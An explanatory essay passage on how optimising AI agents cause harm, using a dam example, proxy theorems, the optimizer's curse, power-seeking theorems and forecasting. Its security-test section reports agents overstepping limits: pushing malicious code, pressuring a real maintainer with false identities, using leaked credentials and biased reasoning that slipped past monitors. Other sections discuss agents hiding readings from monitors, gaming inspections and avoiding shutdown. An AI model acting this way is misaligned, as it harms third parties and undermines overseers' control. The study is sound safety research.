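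Armstrong expects a powerful agent to build spare capacity, take control of its supply chains and remove people who might get in the way. Yudkowsky gives a similar example, in which an agent scores 1 if a cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. The agent can still raise its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent by building helpers to keep refilling the cauldron.

However, a modest target greatly weakens an agent's incentive to take control, at least where the attempt is risky. If the flow already stays close enough to 50 for an expected score of −25, perfect control would raise the score only to 0, while a shutdown that stopped the flow would lower it to −2,500. Trying for perfect control would then be worthwhile only if the chance of a shutdown were below 1 per cent. An agent that simply maximised the flow, and could double it from 50 to 100, would accept any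 chance of failure up to 50 per cent.

### Putting the missing variable back

The designers could also add the river to the agent's objective. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that including everything people value is not enough if the agent trades one thing off against another at the wrong rate. The agent in the paper wants more of every attribute that people want more of. Its choices end up on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. If the possible attribute values are bounded, for any state on the frontier, however little people value it, some agent of this kind would steer towards it.

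On the dam's frontier, the agent uses all 100 units, and the worst splits have a true value of about 0. An agent can reach one of these splits with an objective that looks fairly reasonable, such as a + 0.9b, which values a unit of water in the river at nine tenths of a unit in the turbines. Moving a unit to the turbines always gains a tenth of a point, so the agent leaves the river with 0.01 units, exactly as if it gave the river no value. The river does better under ln a + 0.01 ln b, which gives it only a hundredth of the turbines' weight but has diminishing returns. The agent then leaves the river about 1 unit, and the true value is 4.59.

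Cross and colleagues also consider agents that disagree with people about only a few states of the world. In their railway example, an agent controls two switches, which together have four possible positions. It agrees with people about the value of three of them, but values the fourth, in which two trains crash, at 1, while people value it at 0. A standard model of optimisation multiplies the probability of each state by e^(kg), where g is the agent's value for the state and k is its optimising power, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the four positions start out equally likely, the chance of a crash is 25 per cent at k = 0, 31 per cent at k = 1 and 70 per cent at k = 10. As k grows further, the crash becomes almost certain.

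In a continuous world, any limit on disagreement between an agent's values and ours still allows catastrophe, unless it requires perfect agreement. The agent's values can be close to ours almost everywhere and still have a narrow spike at the worst possible state. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that such a spike is not very natural, and that they have shown only that catastrophic value functions exist, not that training is likely to produce one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is more worrying in this respect, because it doesn't depend on an unlucky choice of proxy. When the attributes compete for resources, optimising any proxy that omits the river leaves the river at its lowest possible level, provided the optimisation settles on a final state.

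### Not valued, or not modelled

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot raises the proxy but do not model how, so their result covers two kinds of agent that are often conflated. One has the river in its world model but gives it no value, while the other has no variable for the river. The second agent represents the gate that feeds the river only as an opening through which the reservoir loses water that could have earned money. Both agents keep the gate shut, so nobody could tell them apart by measuring the river.

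Lanier argued that a killer drone is dangerous because of the machinery that acts on the world, and that it hardly matters whether terrorists, an AI or a random process controls it. The same is true of the river as long as nobody responds, but what the agent knows starts to matter when people object.

Suppose the village measures the river in one week out of every four. If it ever finds less than 5 units, a court will order the dam to release at least 40 units every week from then on. An agent with no model of the measurements or the court leaves the river dry and soon triggers the order. From then on the turbines get 60 units, the river gets 40, and the true value is 7.78, almost the best possible. An agent that can predict the measurements and the court releases 5 units in the weeks when the village measures and 0.01 in the others. Its turbines get 98.7 units on average, about 65 per cent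 more than the first agent's get under the order, and the average true value is 1.54. The second agent does far more damage because it never triggers the order.

The ignorant agent causes harm only as a side effect, while the other agent also causes harm strategically, which takes more than having a variable for the river in its model.

An agent that knows about the river can also protect it. One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute constant while it raises the proxy, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. An agent can't deliberately hold the river constant if its model doesn't include the river. The remedy may also prevent the agent from achieving anything. With all the water already in use, keeping the river at 90 units leaves the turbines at 10.

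Their other remedy is for people to revise the proxy regularly, each time including whatever currently adds the most value for the resources it uses, which at the start would be the turbines. People could let the agent raise the turbine flow to 50 and then stop it. Regular revision works if the agent doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere with the revisions. Neth objects that people use proxies because they can't measure everything they care about. A weaker rule, to stop the agent as soon as things get worse, requires people to know only whether true value is rising or falling. Even that can be hard to tell if the fish take two years to die out.

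Somebody therefore has to monitor whatever the agent ignores. If the agent can predict that a low reading will lead them to cut its revenue, it has a reason to keep them from ever seeing one.

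## Does a wrong model make a strong optimiser harmless?

So far the dam agent has been right about everything it modelled. It expected more revenue from a dry river and got it, and the damage fell on things it left out of its model or did not value. Real agents also make mistakes about the things they do model. False beliefs about dams ought to make an agent bad at running one, but they don't necessarily make a strong optimiser harmless. It compares a great many plans, and the plan it picks is more likely than most to be one it has misjudged.

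### How search selects for error

Suppose an agent estimates the value of several options, and its estimates are right on average, though some are too high and others too low. It picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate may be high because the option is good or because the agent overestimated it, so the chosen option usually turns out worse than it looked. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and showed that it occurs even when every estimate is unbiased.

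The effect grows with the number of options. The table assumes that all the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1.

| Number of options | Average overestimate of the best-looking one |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

The overestimate is smaller when some options really are better than others, because the best option's higher true value is then often enough to get it chosen. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best 73 per cent of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.54. With values three standard deviations apart, the figures are 98 per cent and 0.07. These numbers come from a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007), who had originally reported 0.22 instead of 0.54.

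Suppose the dam's present schedule reliably earns $100,000 a week. The agent considers new schedules that would each earn $90,000, but its forecasts of their earnings have errors with a standard deviation of $10,000. If it considers one new schedule, there is a 16 per cent chance that the forecast exceeds $100,000. With ten, the chance that at least one forecast does is 82 per cent. With 1,000, it is practically certain, and the highest forecast is typically about $122,000. The agent then switches and loses $10,000 a week, a mistake it would have been less likely to make if it had considered fewer schedules.

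Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior expectation. If the true values of such options vary around a mean μ with variance τ², and the errors have variance σ², an option with estimate V has a corrected value of

μ + (τ² / (τ² + σ²)) · (V − μ).

In the example, the new schedules all had the same true earnings, so the correction would set every forecast to $90,000 and the agent would keep the old schedule. Suppose instead that true earnings vary as much as the errors, with a standard deviation of $10,000. The highest forecast among 1,000 schedules would then be about $136,000. The correction halves its lead over the mean, giving about $113,000, which is what schedules chosen this way earn on average. The uncorrected forecast exaggerates the gain, but the agent still earns about $13,000 a week more than with the old schedule. Random error makes a strong search less effective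 than it appears, but often still quite effective.

The correction works only if the agent knows how large its errors are, which is difficult when they are larger for some options than for others. Suppose 100 schedules resemble past ones and have forecast errors of $2,000, while another 100 are unlike any used before and have errors of $20,000. If all 200 would really earn $90,000, the highest forecast will be about $95,000 among the familiar schedules and about $140,000 among the unfamiliar ones. An agent that doesn't correct its forecasts will almost always choose an unfamiliar schedule.

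Planners that learn their models from data have the same problem, which reinforcement learning researchers call model exploitation. A learned model tends to be accurate where it has plenty of data and unreliable elsewhere, and a planner that searches beyond the data will find the actions the model most overrates. For example, the dam's records might cover releases of up to 60 units an hour, with revenue rising in a straight line. The planner extends the line and chooses 120 units, although the turbines can use only 80. An agent that copied past releases would avoid this error. The village also built its houses with past releases in mind, so a release far above that range is the most likely to flood them.

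### When the missing variable shaped the data

A model can also be badly wrong about familiar actions, and more data of the same kind may not help. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that can visit a forest, where it is equally likely to meet a teddy bear or a grizzly. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy bear, −0.5 for hugging the grizzly and 0 for running away. The agent can see which bear it has met, but its partial model predicts the reward from the actions alone.

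Suppose the agent has hugged 19 out of 20 teddy bears and 1 out of 20 grizzlies, and run from the other grizzlies. Visits that ended in a hug earned 0.925 on average, so the model predicts 0.925 for a plan to visit the forest and hug whatever turns up. The plan is really worth 0.25, because the agent would also hug the grizzlies it used to run from.

The mistake matters when the agent could stay at home and earn 0.6. Staying home is the best choice, since even an agent that looks before it hugs earns only 0.5 in the forest. But the model's estimate for the forest is close to 1, so the agent goes there. If it then looks first and hugs only teddy bears, its new records repeat the old mistake. Rezende and colleagues suggest a medical parallel, in which a model wrongly learns from hospital records that leaving hospital makes patients healthier.

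Alver and Precup's squirrel could safely ignore the weather because the weather had no bearing on its run. The forest agent's model ignores something the agent uses when it acts, so the omitted variable is a confounder, a hidden influence on both the action and the result. Rezende and colleagues remedy this by giving the model an extra input from inside the agent, taken from a point between what the agent knows and what it does. The model can then separate the effect of an action from the reasons for it. This requires access to the agent's workings, which designers don't have when the records describe what other people did.

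### When a failing plan does damage

Suppose the dam's former operators opened the gates wide only when they expected a storm. The agent learns from records of releases and water levels, without weather forecasts. In those records the reservoir is nearly always full again two days after a wide opening, so the agent concludes that wide openings cause no lasting loss of water. It tries one in a dry August when the price is high. The water floods the village, and for months afterwards the dam has almost nothing to sell. The agent's wrong model made it fail badly by its own measure, but also led it to flood the village.

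A wrong model does protect people from strategic harm, which depends on a plan's success. If the agent has the wrong dates for the river inspector's visits, it will flood the river in front of the inspector and be fined. Strategic harm is therefore more sensitive to model error than side-effect harm.

Whether a wrong model makes a strong optimiser harmless depends largely on where the error is. An agent that misunderstands how the gates work can do little with them, but one that understands the gates and is wrong about what lies downstream can still open them. It may never discover its mistake from the results it monitors.

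### Would an agent that knew its limits hold back?

An agent might know that its model is unreliable and act cautiously. *AGI is likely to be cautious*, a LessWrong post, uses this idea to dispute Russell's remark about extreme values. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) The post argues that an agent will push neglected variables to extremes only if it knows its environment perfectly. An agent that wants to make as many paperclips as possible might not know some piece of physics that would ruin its plan, or might attract a hostile civilisation by using so much power. It would do better to avoid irreversible steps, learn more first, and make paperclips only from resources it could spare.

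Decision theory supports part of this. Suppose the dam agent could blast a second tunnel. It gains 10 if the rock is sound, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the rock is unsound, and then the dam wall cracks and the agent loses 200. Blasting has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11. A survey lowers the payoff by 1 but shows whether the rock is sound. If the agent surveys first and blasts only if the rock is sound, the expected value rises to 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, so it surveys first.

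However, the agent is only protecting its own revenue. If unsound rock would instead bring a hillside down on the village and leave the dam intact, blasting is worth 10 whatever the rock is like, and the survey is a waste of money. An agent avoids irreversibly losing things that matter, or might turn out to matter, to its goal. The post's author accepts that such caution probably doesn't improve humanity's chances of survival, because an AI could store human DNA and regard our extinction as reversible.

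Learning can also do harm. One commenter argues that an agent worried about distant corners of the universe would want a better telescope than any on Earth, which would take a good share of the Earth's resources, and would want to make sure nobody could switch it off in the meantime. The commenter adds that the agent could take control of the Earth without killing anyone, then take its time deciding whether killing people would be a mistake. Uncertainty may also give the agent a reason to hold spare resources in case it is wrong. Another commenter objects that the post doesn't address whether the value of information would itself push variables to extremes. The author replies that Russell's claim comes from a kind of optimisation in which any state is available at any time, whereas in the real world some choices permanently rule out others. That is a sound reason for an agent to keep its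 options open, but it doesn't show that those options will be ones people want.

Caution also depends on an agent recognising the gaps in its knowledge. Nearly all of the forest agent's recorded hugs earned 1, so its records give it no evidence that hugging is risky. The caution argument works best for gaps that an agent can recognise, and these are probably not the most dangerous ones.

Another commenter agrees that AGIs may be cautious at first, but expects a reckless one to defeat them eventually unless the cautious ones become good enough at defending one another. The commenter gives no model of how this would happen. Reckless agents often ruin themselves, so the outcome depends on how many there are and whether one success is enough to leave the other agents unable to compete.

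### How consistent are the errors of AI systems?

If AI systems mostly fail at random, their failures might resemble accidents more than campaigns. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this. They ran language models repeatedly on the same tasks, generally at least 30 times each, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average result and the right one, and variance measures how widely the results scatter around their average. Suppose a dam agent should release 50 units. If it always releases 60, its squared bias is 100 and its variance is 0. If it releases 40 or 60 with equal probability, its bias is 0 and its variance is 100. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error (squared bias plus variance) "error-incoherence", which is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

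The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about safety. The systems were Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which Anthropic describes as frontier models at the time of the research, in summer 2025. The longer a system reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Even when Hägele and colleagues divided repeated attempts at the same question by length, the longer half showed more incoherence, although both halves were about equally accurate.

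Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate the steps an optimiser takes to reach the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew, which suggests that they learned what to aim at sooner than they learned to keep to a long course of action. Averaging several answers to a question reduces variance in proportion to the number of answers, but an agent can't average several attempts at an irreversible action.

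Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure of incoherence, which is the share of error due to variance, gives limited support for this. A system with a squared bias of 80 and a variance of 20 has an incoherence of 20 per cent. If an improved version has a squared bias of 2 and a variance of 8, its incoherence rises to 80 per cent, although its behaviour is less random. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* says the paper switches between this technical sense of incoherence and the everyday one. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle whether the conclusion is right.

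The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that training had not significantly rewarded the wrong thing. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as systems improve and other errors shrink. An agent that maximises a proxy, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, is such a case.

Even a truly inconsistent system may be dangerous. A commenter on the Alignment Forum made this argument in response to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the 2023 essay that inspired the study. The commenter notes that few people pursue a single consistent goal, yet people build roads and helicopters, which would hardly ever arise by accident. The commenter thinks a system good enough at achieving outcomes is dangerous whether or not it is consistent.

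### Agents that took real people for part of a test

In 2026 several AI agents harmed or tried to harm real targets during security tests, and their written reasoning often described those targets as part of the exercise. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, discovered one such case in July. It had asked agents to find protected data in a simulated network, deliberately given them internet access and switched off safeguards against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven language models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

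In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and used false identities to pressure the person who maintained it. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 referred to the people involved as "personas". iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage in which the agent judged that GitHub was probably real, though it still seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise.

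In a September 2026 report, Anthropic examined four earlier incidents. In each, the tester had told Claude, Anthropic's family of models, that it had no internet access, but a configuration error left it connected. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security firms that scan new packages. One of these systems leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter a firm's live database. Anthropic has not yet studied in depth the incident involving an early version of Opus 4.6, so the table compares only the other three with the AISI case.

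| System | What it took its situation to be | What happened when researchers replayed the run with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company that belonged to the exercise | It attacked much less often when clues showed that nobody had authorised the attack |
| Internal Anthropic research model | The internet was a complete replica | It had stopped in the original run on realising its mistake, but continued in most replays |
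| Mythos 5 (software package) | The internet was a simulation | Hints that it was real made no clear difference; a flat statement stopped the original plan |
| Mythos 5 (AISI test) | The maintainer was a simulated person | It attacked as often as before |

Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports a similar error by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which broke into a real website during another misconfigured test. OpenAI says the model mistook the site for part of the simulation.

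None of these mistakes made the agents harmless, because whether a target is real has little effect on how to attack it. Anthropic found five points at which Mythos 5 saw signs that it was on the real internet and reasoned that its next step would work either way. Being wrong about who was at the other end did not hinder Mythos 5, whereas an agent that was wrong about how GitHub works would soon have run into errors and had to revise its beliefs.

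The evidence also casts doubt on whether Mythos 5 made an honest mistake. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the package incident on its own, and the copies judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognised signs of the real internet in its reasoning after only about 1 in every 100 actions. Anthropic also interrupted replays of the run to ask about real effects. Mythos 5 acknowledged them in about 88 per cent of answers when asked shortly after it settled on its plan, but in almost none by the time it published the package. In July, Anthropic said that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. It now thinks the reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let the task continue.

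*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more accurate picture of its situation would have stopped Mythos 5 from attacking in AISI's incident. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added statements that the maintainer was a real person or that the internet was real, and let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation with no outside connection. In other copies of the simulation, they asked it whether the attack would harm anyone. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

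Anthropic obtained a more encouraging result in the package incident. At one point in the run, adding evidence that the target was real made Mythos 5 acknowledge that it might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from 11 per cent, but the share in which it acted stayed at around 45 per cent. Adding an explicit one-line statement that the host was on the public internet reduced attempts by the original route to zero, although in 22 per cent of replays Mythos 5 looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

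The position of the warning may explain some of the difference. Anthropic's line was in the most recent output, whereas the additions in the AISI study were in a long summary that also contained opposing claims. In another of Anthropic's tests, a reminder of which systems were in bounds stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when it came just before the next action, but in 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier.

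Mythos 5's conduct alone doesn't show what went wrong, as with the two dam agents that leave the river dry. It could have failed to register that the maintainer was real, or registered it and carried on. Its answers show that it could work out the truth when asked. Its retreat after a flat statement suggests that the truth influenced it somewhat, though in most conditions not enough to outweigh the task. Correcting an agent's world model prevents harm only if the agent gives enough weight to what it learns.

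Hägele and colleagues' measure would class much of this conduct as incoherent. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs. If those 9 runs score 1 and the rest score 0, which is the right score, the squared bias is about 0.04 and the variance about 0.17, so four fifths of the error is variance. Yet Mythos 5 could be extremely persistent within a run, and the package incident went on for almost 1,900 actions. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the AISI run from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time. By the same scoring, variance is only about a sixth of the error in those replays. An agent may therefore be quite predictable once it has started on a course of action,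 even if it was hard to predict whether it would start.

The agent's mistaken reasoning can also mislead the people and systems that oversee it. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that read an agent's reasoning afterwards would have missed the package incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the same behaviour.

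Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight language models through 100 simulated security exercises to find out how common such conduct is. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. The other four did so in at most 1 per cent. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of runs it correctly stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated. Anthropic's newer models behaved much better than Mythos 5, but they suspected far more often that somebody was testing their alignment, so the improvement may not carry over to real work.

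Agents also gave different reasons for stopping. Opus 5 and several others mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped, they mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. GPT-5.5 never attempted to deliver malicious code in these exercises, but if obstacles stopped it, a version better at predicting how to get round them might have gone ahead.

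## Does an agent with short foresight still have reason to seek power?

Gaining power usually means giving something up now for something useful later. If the dam agent buys land for a second reservoir, it spends money for years before it sells any extra electricity. It has a reason to buy only if it cares about those later years and expects the reservoir to be profitable. An agent can be short-sighted because it cares little about the future, which weakens its reason to seek power, or because it can't predict the future, which can strengthen that reason.

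### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study an agent that moves among a finite set of states and receives a reward in each. A reward k steps away is worth γ^k times as much as the same reward now, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about a third as much. The agent knows its environment perfectly and always follows the best policy for its reward function.

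To measure the power that a state gives, they take the average, over many reward functions R, of how well an agent could do from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[ V*_R(s, γ) − R(s) ].

V*_R is the highest discounted reward the agent can achieve. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't affect, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state from which the agent can settle in the better of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

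The theorems compare actions by counting the goals for which each is best. The goals counted are all the ways of rearranging a reward function's rewards among the states. One action "tends" to be optimal, compared with another, if it is best for at least as many of these rearrangements, whatever the starting reward function. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give an example from the video game Pac-Man. The player can die at once, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, death is best in two of the six possible orders and survival is best in the other four.

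Some of the theorems hold at every discount factor γ, but only when the environment is symmetric between two actions, so that everything the agent could do after one has a counterpart, with the same timing, after the other. The theorem that covers the widest range of environments assumes γ = 1, where the agent cares only about its average reward over an endless future. Such an agent tends to end up where it has more final states to choose from, and so tends to avoid shutdown, which offers only one. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others. At γ = 0, the agent takes the largest reward available at the next step, regardless of what options follow.

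As an example of what happens in between, suppose an agent can either accept shutdown now or pass through d other states and then settle in whichever of 99 states has the highest reward. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The chance that carrying on is better is then 1/2 + 0.49γ^d.

| Steps before the 99 options open | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
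| 2 | 62% | 90% | 98% |
| 10 | 50% | 67% | 94% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 80% |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown when this keeps open options two steps away. If the options are fifty steps away, the agent is about as likely to prefer shutdown as to avoid it.

Real agents seldom follow optimal policies, but Turner and Tadepalli show that the counting argument still applies if the agent's way of choosing is "retargetable". Roughly, this means that any goal setting that leads the agent to the smaller set of outcomes can be rearranged into settings that lead it to the larger set. If each has n distinct rearrangements that do so, at least n times as many settings favour the larger set. An agent that greedily takes the largest immediate reward can meet this condition, though one that always presses the same button does not. In the game Montezuma's Revenge,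 with five possible first moves, at least four times as many goal settings lead a greedy agent to choose another move as lead it to choose "down".

The greedy agent usually avoids "down" because any of the four other moves may happen to give the highest immediate reward, not because it is keeping its options open. An agent that moves at random also avoids "down" four times in five. Agents can tend to end up in positions of power without looking ahead at all, but they have a reason to seek power only if they value what it will bring later.

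### The price of waiting

Suppose the dam agent can earn 1 per step forever with its present turbine, or earn nothing for five steps while it installs a better one and then earn 2 per step forever. With a discount factor of γ, keeping the old turbine is worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), and installing the new one is worth 2γ⁵/(1 − γ). The new turbine is worth more only if γ⁵ exceeds 1/2, which requires γ to be above about 0.87. At γ = 0.9 the new turbine is worth 11.8 and the old one 10, but at γ = 0.8 the new one is worth only 3.3 and the old one 5.

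In general, waiting k steps to multiply income by m pays if γ is greater than m^(−1/k).

| Steps without income | Discount factor needed if income then doubles | If income then rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.986 | 0.955 |

An impatient agent therefore still has reason to seek power that comes quickly or brings a very large gain. With a discount factor of 0.7, the dam agent would turn down the new turbine but would give up five steps of income for anything that raised its earnings tenfold. Deadlines have a similar effect. If the agent values income equally at every step before a deadline and ignores income after it, the turbine is worthwhile only when the deadline is more than ten steps away.

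Carlsmith makes the same point about attempts to take over the world. An agent that has to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes longer. How far ahead an agent must look to have reason to seek power therefore depends on how fast it can act. If the dam's owners judge the agent on each year's revenue, it has no reason to start an eighteen-month campaign to win over the regulator, but it might start one that takes a fortnight.

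### Power as a hedge

An agent that cares about the distant future but can't predict it may still have reason to seek power. In a discussion of Turner's theorems, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that gaining power holds up better than pursuing a goal directly when the agent's model is wrong or circumstances change. Turner agreed that seeking power is a good rule of thumb for an agent that can only plan a few steps ahead.

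Suppose a direct plan is worth 10 if the agent's model is right and nothing if it is wrong, while a general resource, such as money, is worth 6 either way. If the agent assigns probability p to its model being right, the direct plan has an expected value of 10p. An agent that is less than 60 per cent sure therefore takes the resource, while one that is certain takes the direct plan. Here, poor prediction gives the agent more reason to seek power. Chess programs have long used a similar hedge. A program that can't search to the end of the game scores the furthest positions it reaches partly by counting pieces, because extra pieces help in most of the ways the game could continue from there.

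The hedge works only if the agent is right about the resource. If there is a one in three chance that somebody will confiscate the money, the money is worth 4 on average instead of 6, and the agent prefers the direct plan once it is more than 40 per cent sure of that plan. The agent must also find out later what to spend the money on. Hedging also takes patience, because if the resource pays off five steps later than the direct plan, an agent with a discount factor of 0.87 values the payoff of 6 at only about 3.

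Ignorance also affects which kinds of power are worth having. Turner and colleagues imagine an agent with an astronomical number of possible actions. In one place, half of the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. In a second place, one action leads to a first outcome, one to a second, and all the others to a third. With random rewards, a fully informed agent has a power of 3/4 in the second place and 2/3 in the first. An agent that has only tried actions at random will almost certainly not have found the two actions that lead to the rare outcomes, so its power is 1/2 in the second place and still 2/3 in the first.

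An agent with a poor model therefore does best to hedge by seeking power it knows how to use. Money is useful to almost any agent that can buy things. A shrewd politician might turn a seat on the regional council into control of the whole valley, but the seat is of no use to the dam agent. An ignorant agent can also gain power just by learning what its actions do.

### How far ahead can an agent predict?

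How often agents need such hedges depends partly on how predictable the world is. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small errors double at roughly regular intervals. If they double every two days, data a thousand times better adds only about 20 days to a forecast, because a thousand is about ten doublings, and data a million times better adds about 40. Chaos interferes less with judgements about power than with forecasts of particular events. In May, the dam agent can't know which days in August will be hot, but it can be fairly sure that water stored until August will sell.

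Frequent correction can make up for much of an agent's lack of foresight. If an agent running a dam measures the river's flow to within 1 per cent every two days, and errors double in that time, its estimate is never off by more than about 2 per cent, however many years it runs the dam. Correction works where mistakes show up quickly and the agent can undo them. It helps little in deciding whether to build a dam that takes seven years to finish, and it can't undo the harm to a village the agent has already flooded.

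An agent that corrects its plans frequently also needs something to aim for between corrections. If it sold as much water as each day's price justified, it could update its measurements every morning and still reach August with an empty reservoir. A rule such as "keep the reservoir half full until July" would prevent this without a detailed forecast, and it would do so by preserving the agent's power. Frequent correction can make long forecasts unnecessary, but if anything it makes power more useful, because an agent that puts off decisions needs resources to act on them later.

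Human affairs may be more predictable than the weather. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. Skill multiplied the useful range by five, whereas better data in the weather example only adds a fixed number of days.

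In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams with simple automated tools. The evidence then available supported them. In the first published results from ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of questions about future events, expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model.

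The gap between AI systems and expert forecasters closed quickly. In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* described a system that performed statistically indistinguishably from experts on ForecastBench. *AI forecasting in 2026* objected that statistical noise or leaks of information from after the forecast date could still explain claims of parity. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system ranked above superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events.

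The superforecasters in that comparison had made their forecasts in 2024, so the result depends on a statistical extrapolation. This is the main objection in *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts. That objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus Cup, a tournament in which people and AIs answer the same questions. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting firm, regards such tournaments as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. Even so, he has abandoned his view of a year earlier that language models can't compete with the best human forecasters.

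Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held up badly. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of their essay, lists their forecasting claim among those that events have falsified or soon will. They could still argue that matching people is not meaningfully outperforming them, and that none of these results compares AI with a well-equipped human team. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander thinks it about 70 per cent likely that AI will forecast far better than the best people, and 30 per cent likely that it will level off near them because the rest is chance. One argument for a plateau comes from a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent on sports. Alexander replies that sport is a poor guide to everything else because leagues work hard to keep results uncertain.

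These tests also measure a slightly different skill from the one a planner needs, which is predicting what would follow from each plan it could choose. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. It also reports that experts still rate the best superforecasters above AI on conditional questions.

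Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner, as the forest agent's records did. If voters turn to one party whenever the economy is already failing, its victories will tend to come before bad years even if its policies do no harm. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute test causal forecasts directly in a clone of the strategy game Civilization, where they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. Nobody yet knows how good AI forecasts are over decades.

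People have always sought power with only human foresight, so an agent doesn't need better foresight than ours to have reason to seek it. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor were right that AI won't predict events much better than people do, AI agents would still have as much use for money and allies as anyone else. Better prediction makes an agent more likely to get the power it seeks, but it also makes it more attractive to pursue a goal directly, without gaining power first.

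### From useful to pursued

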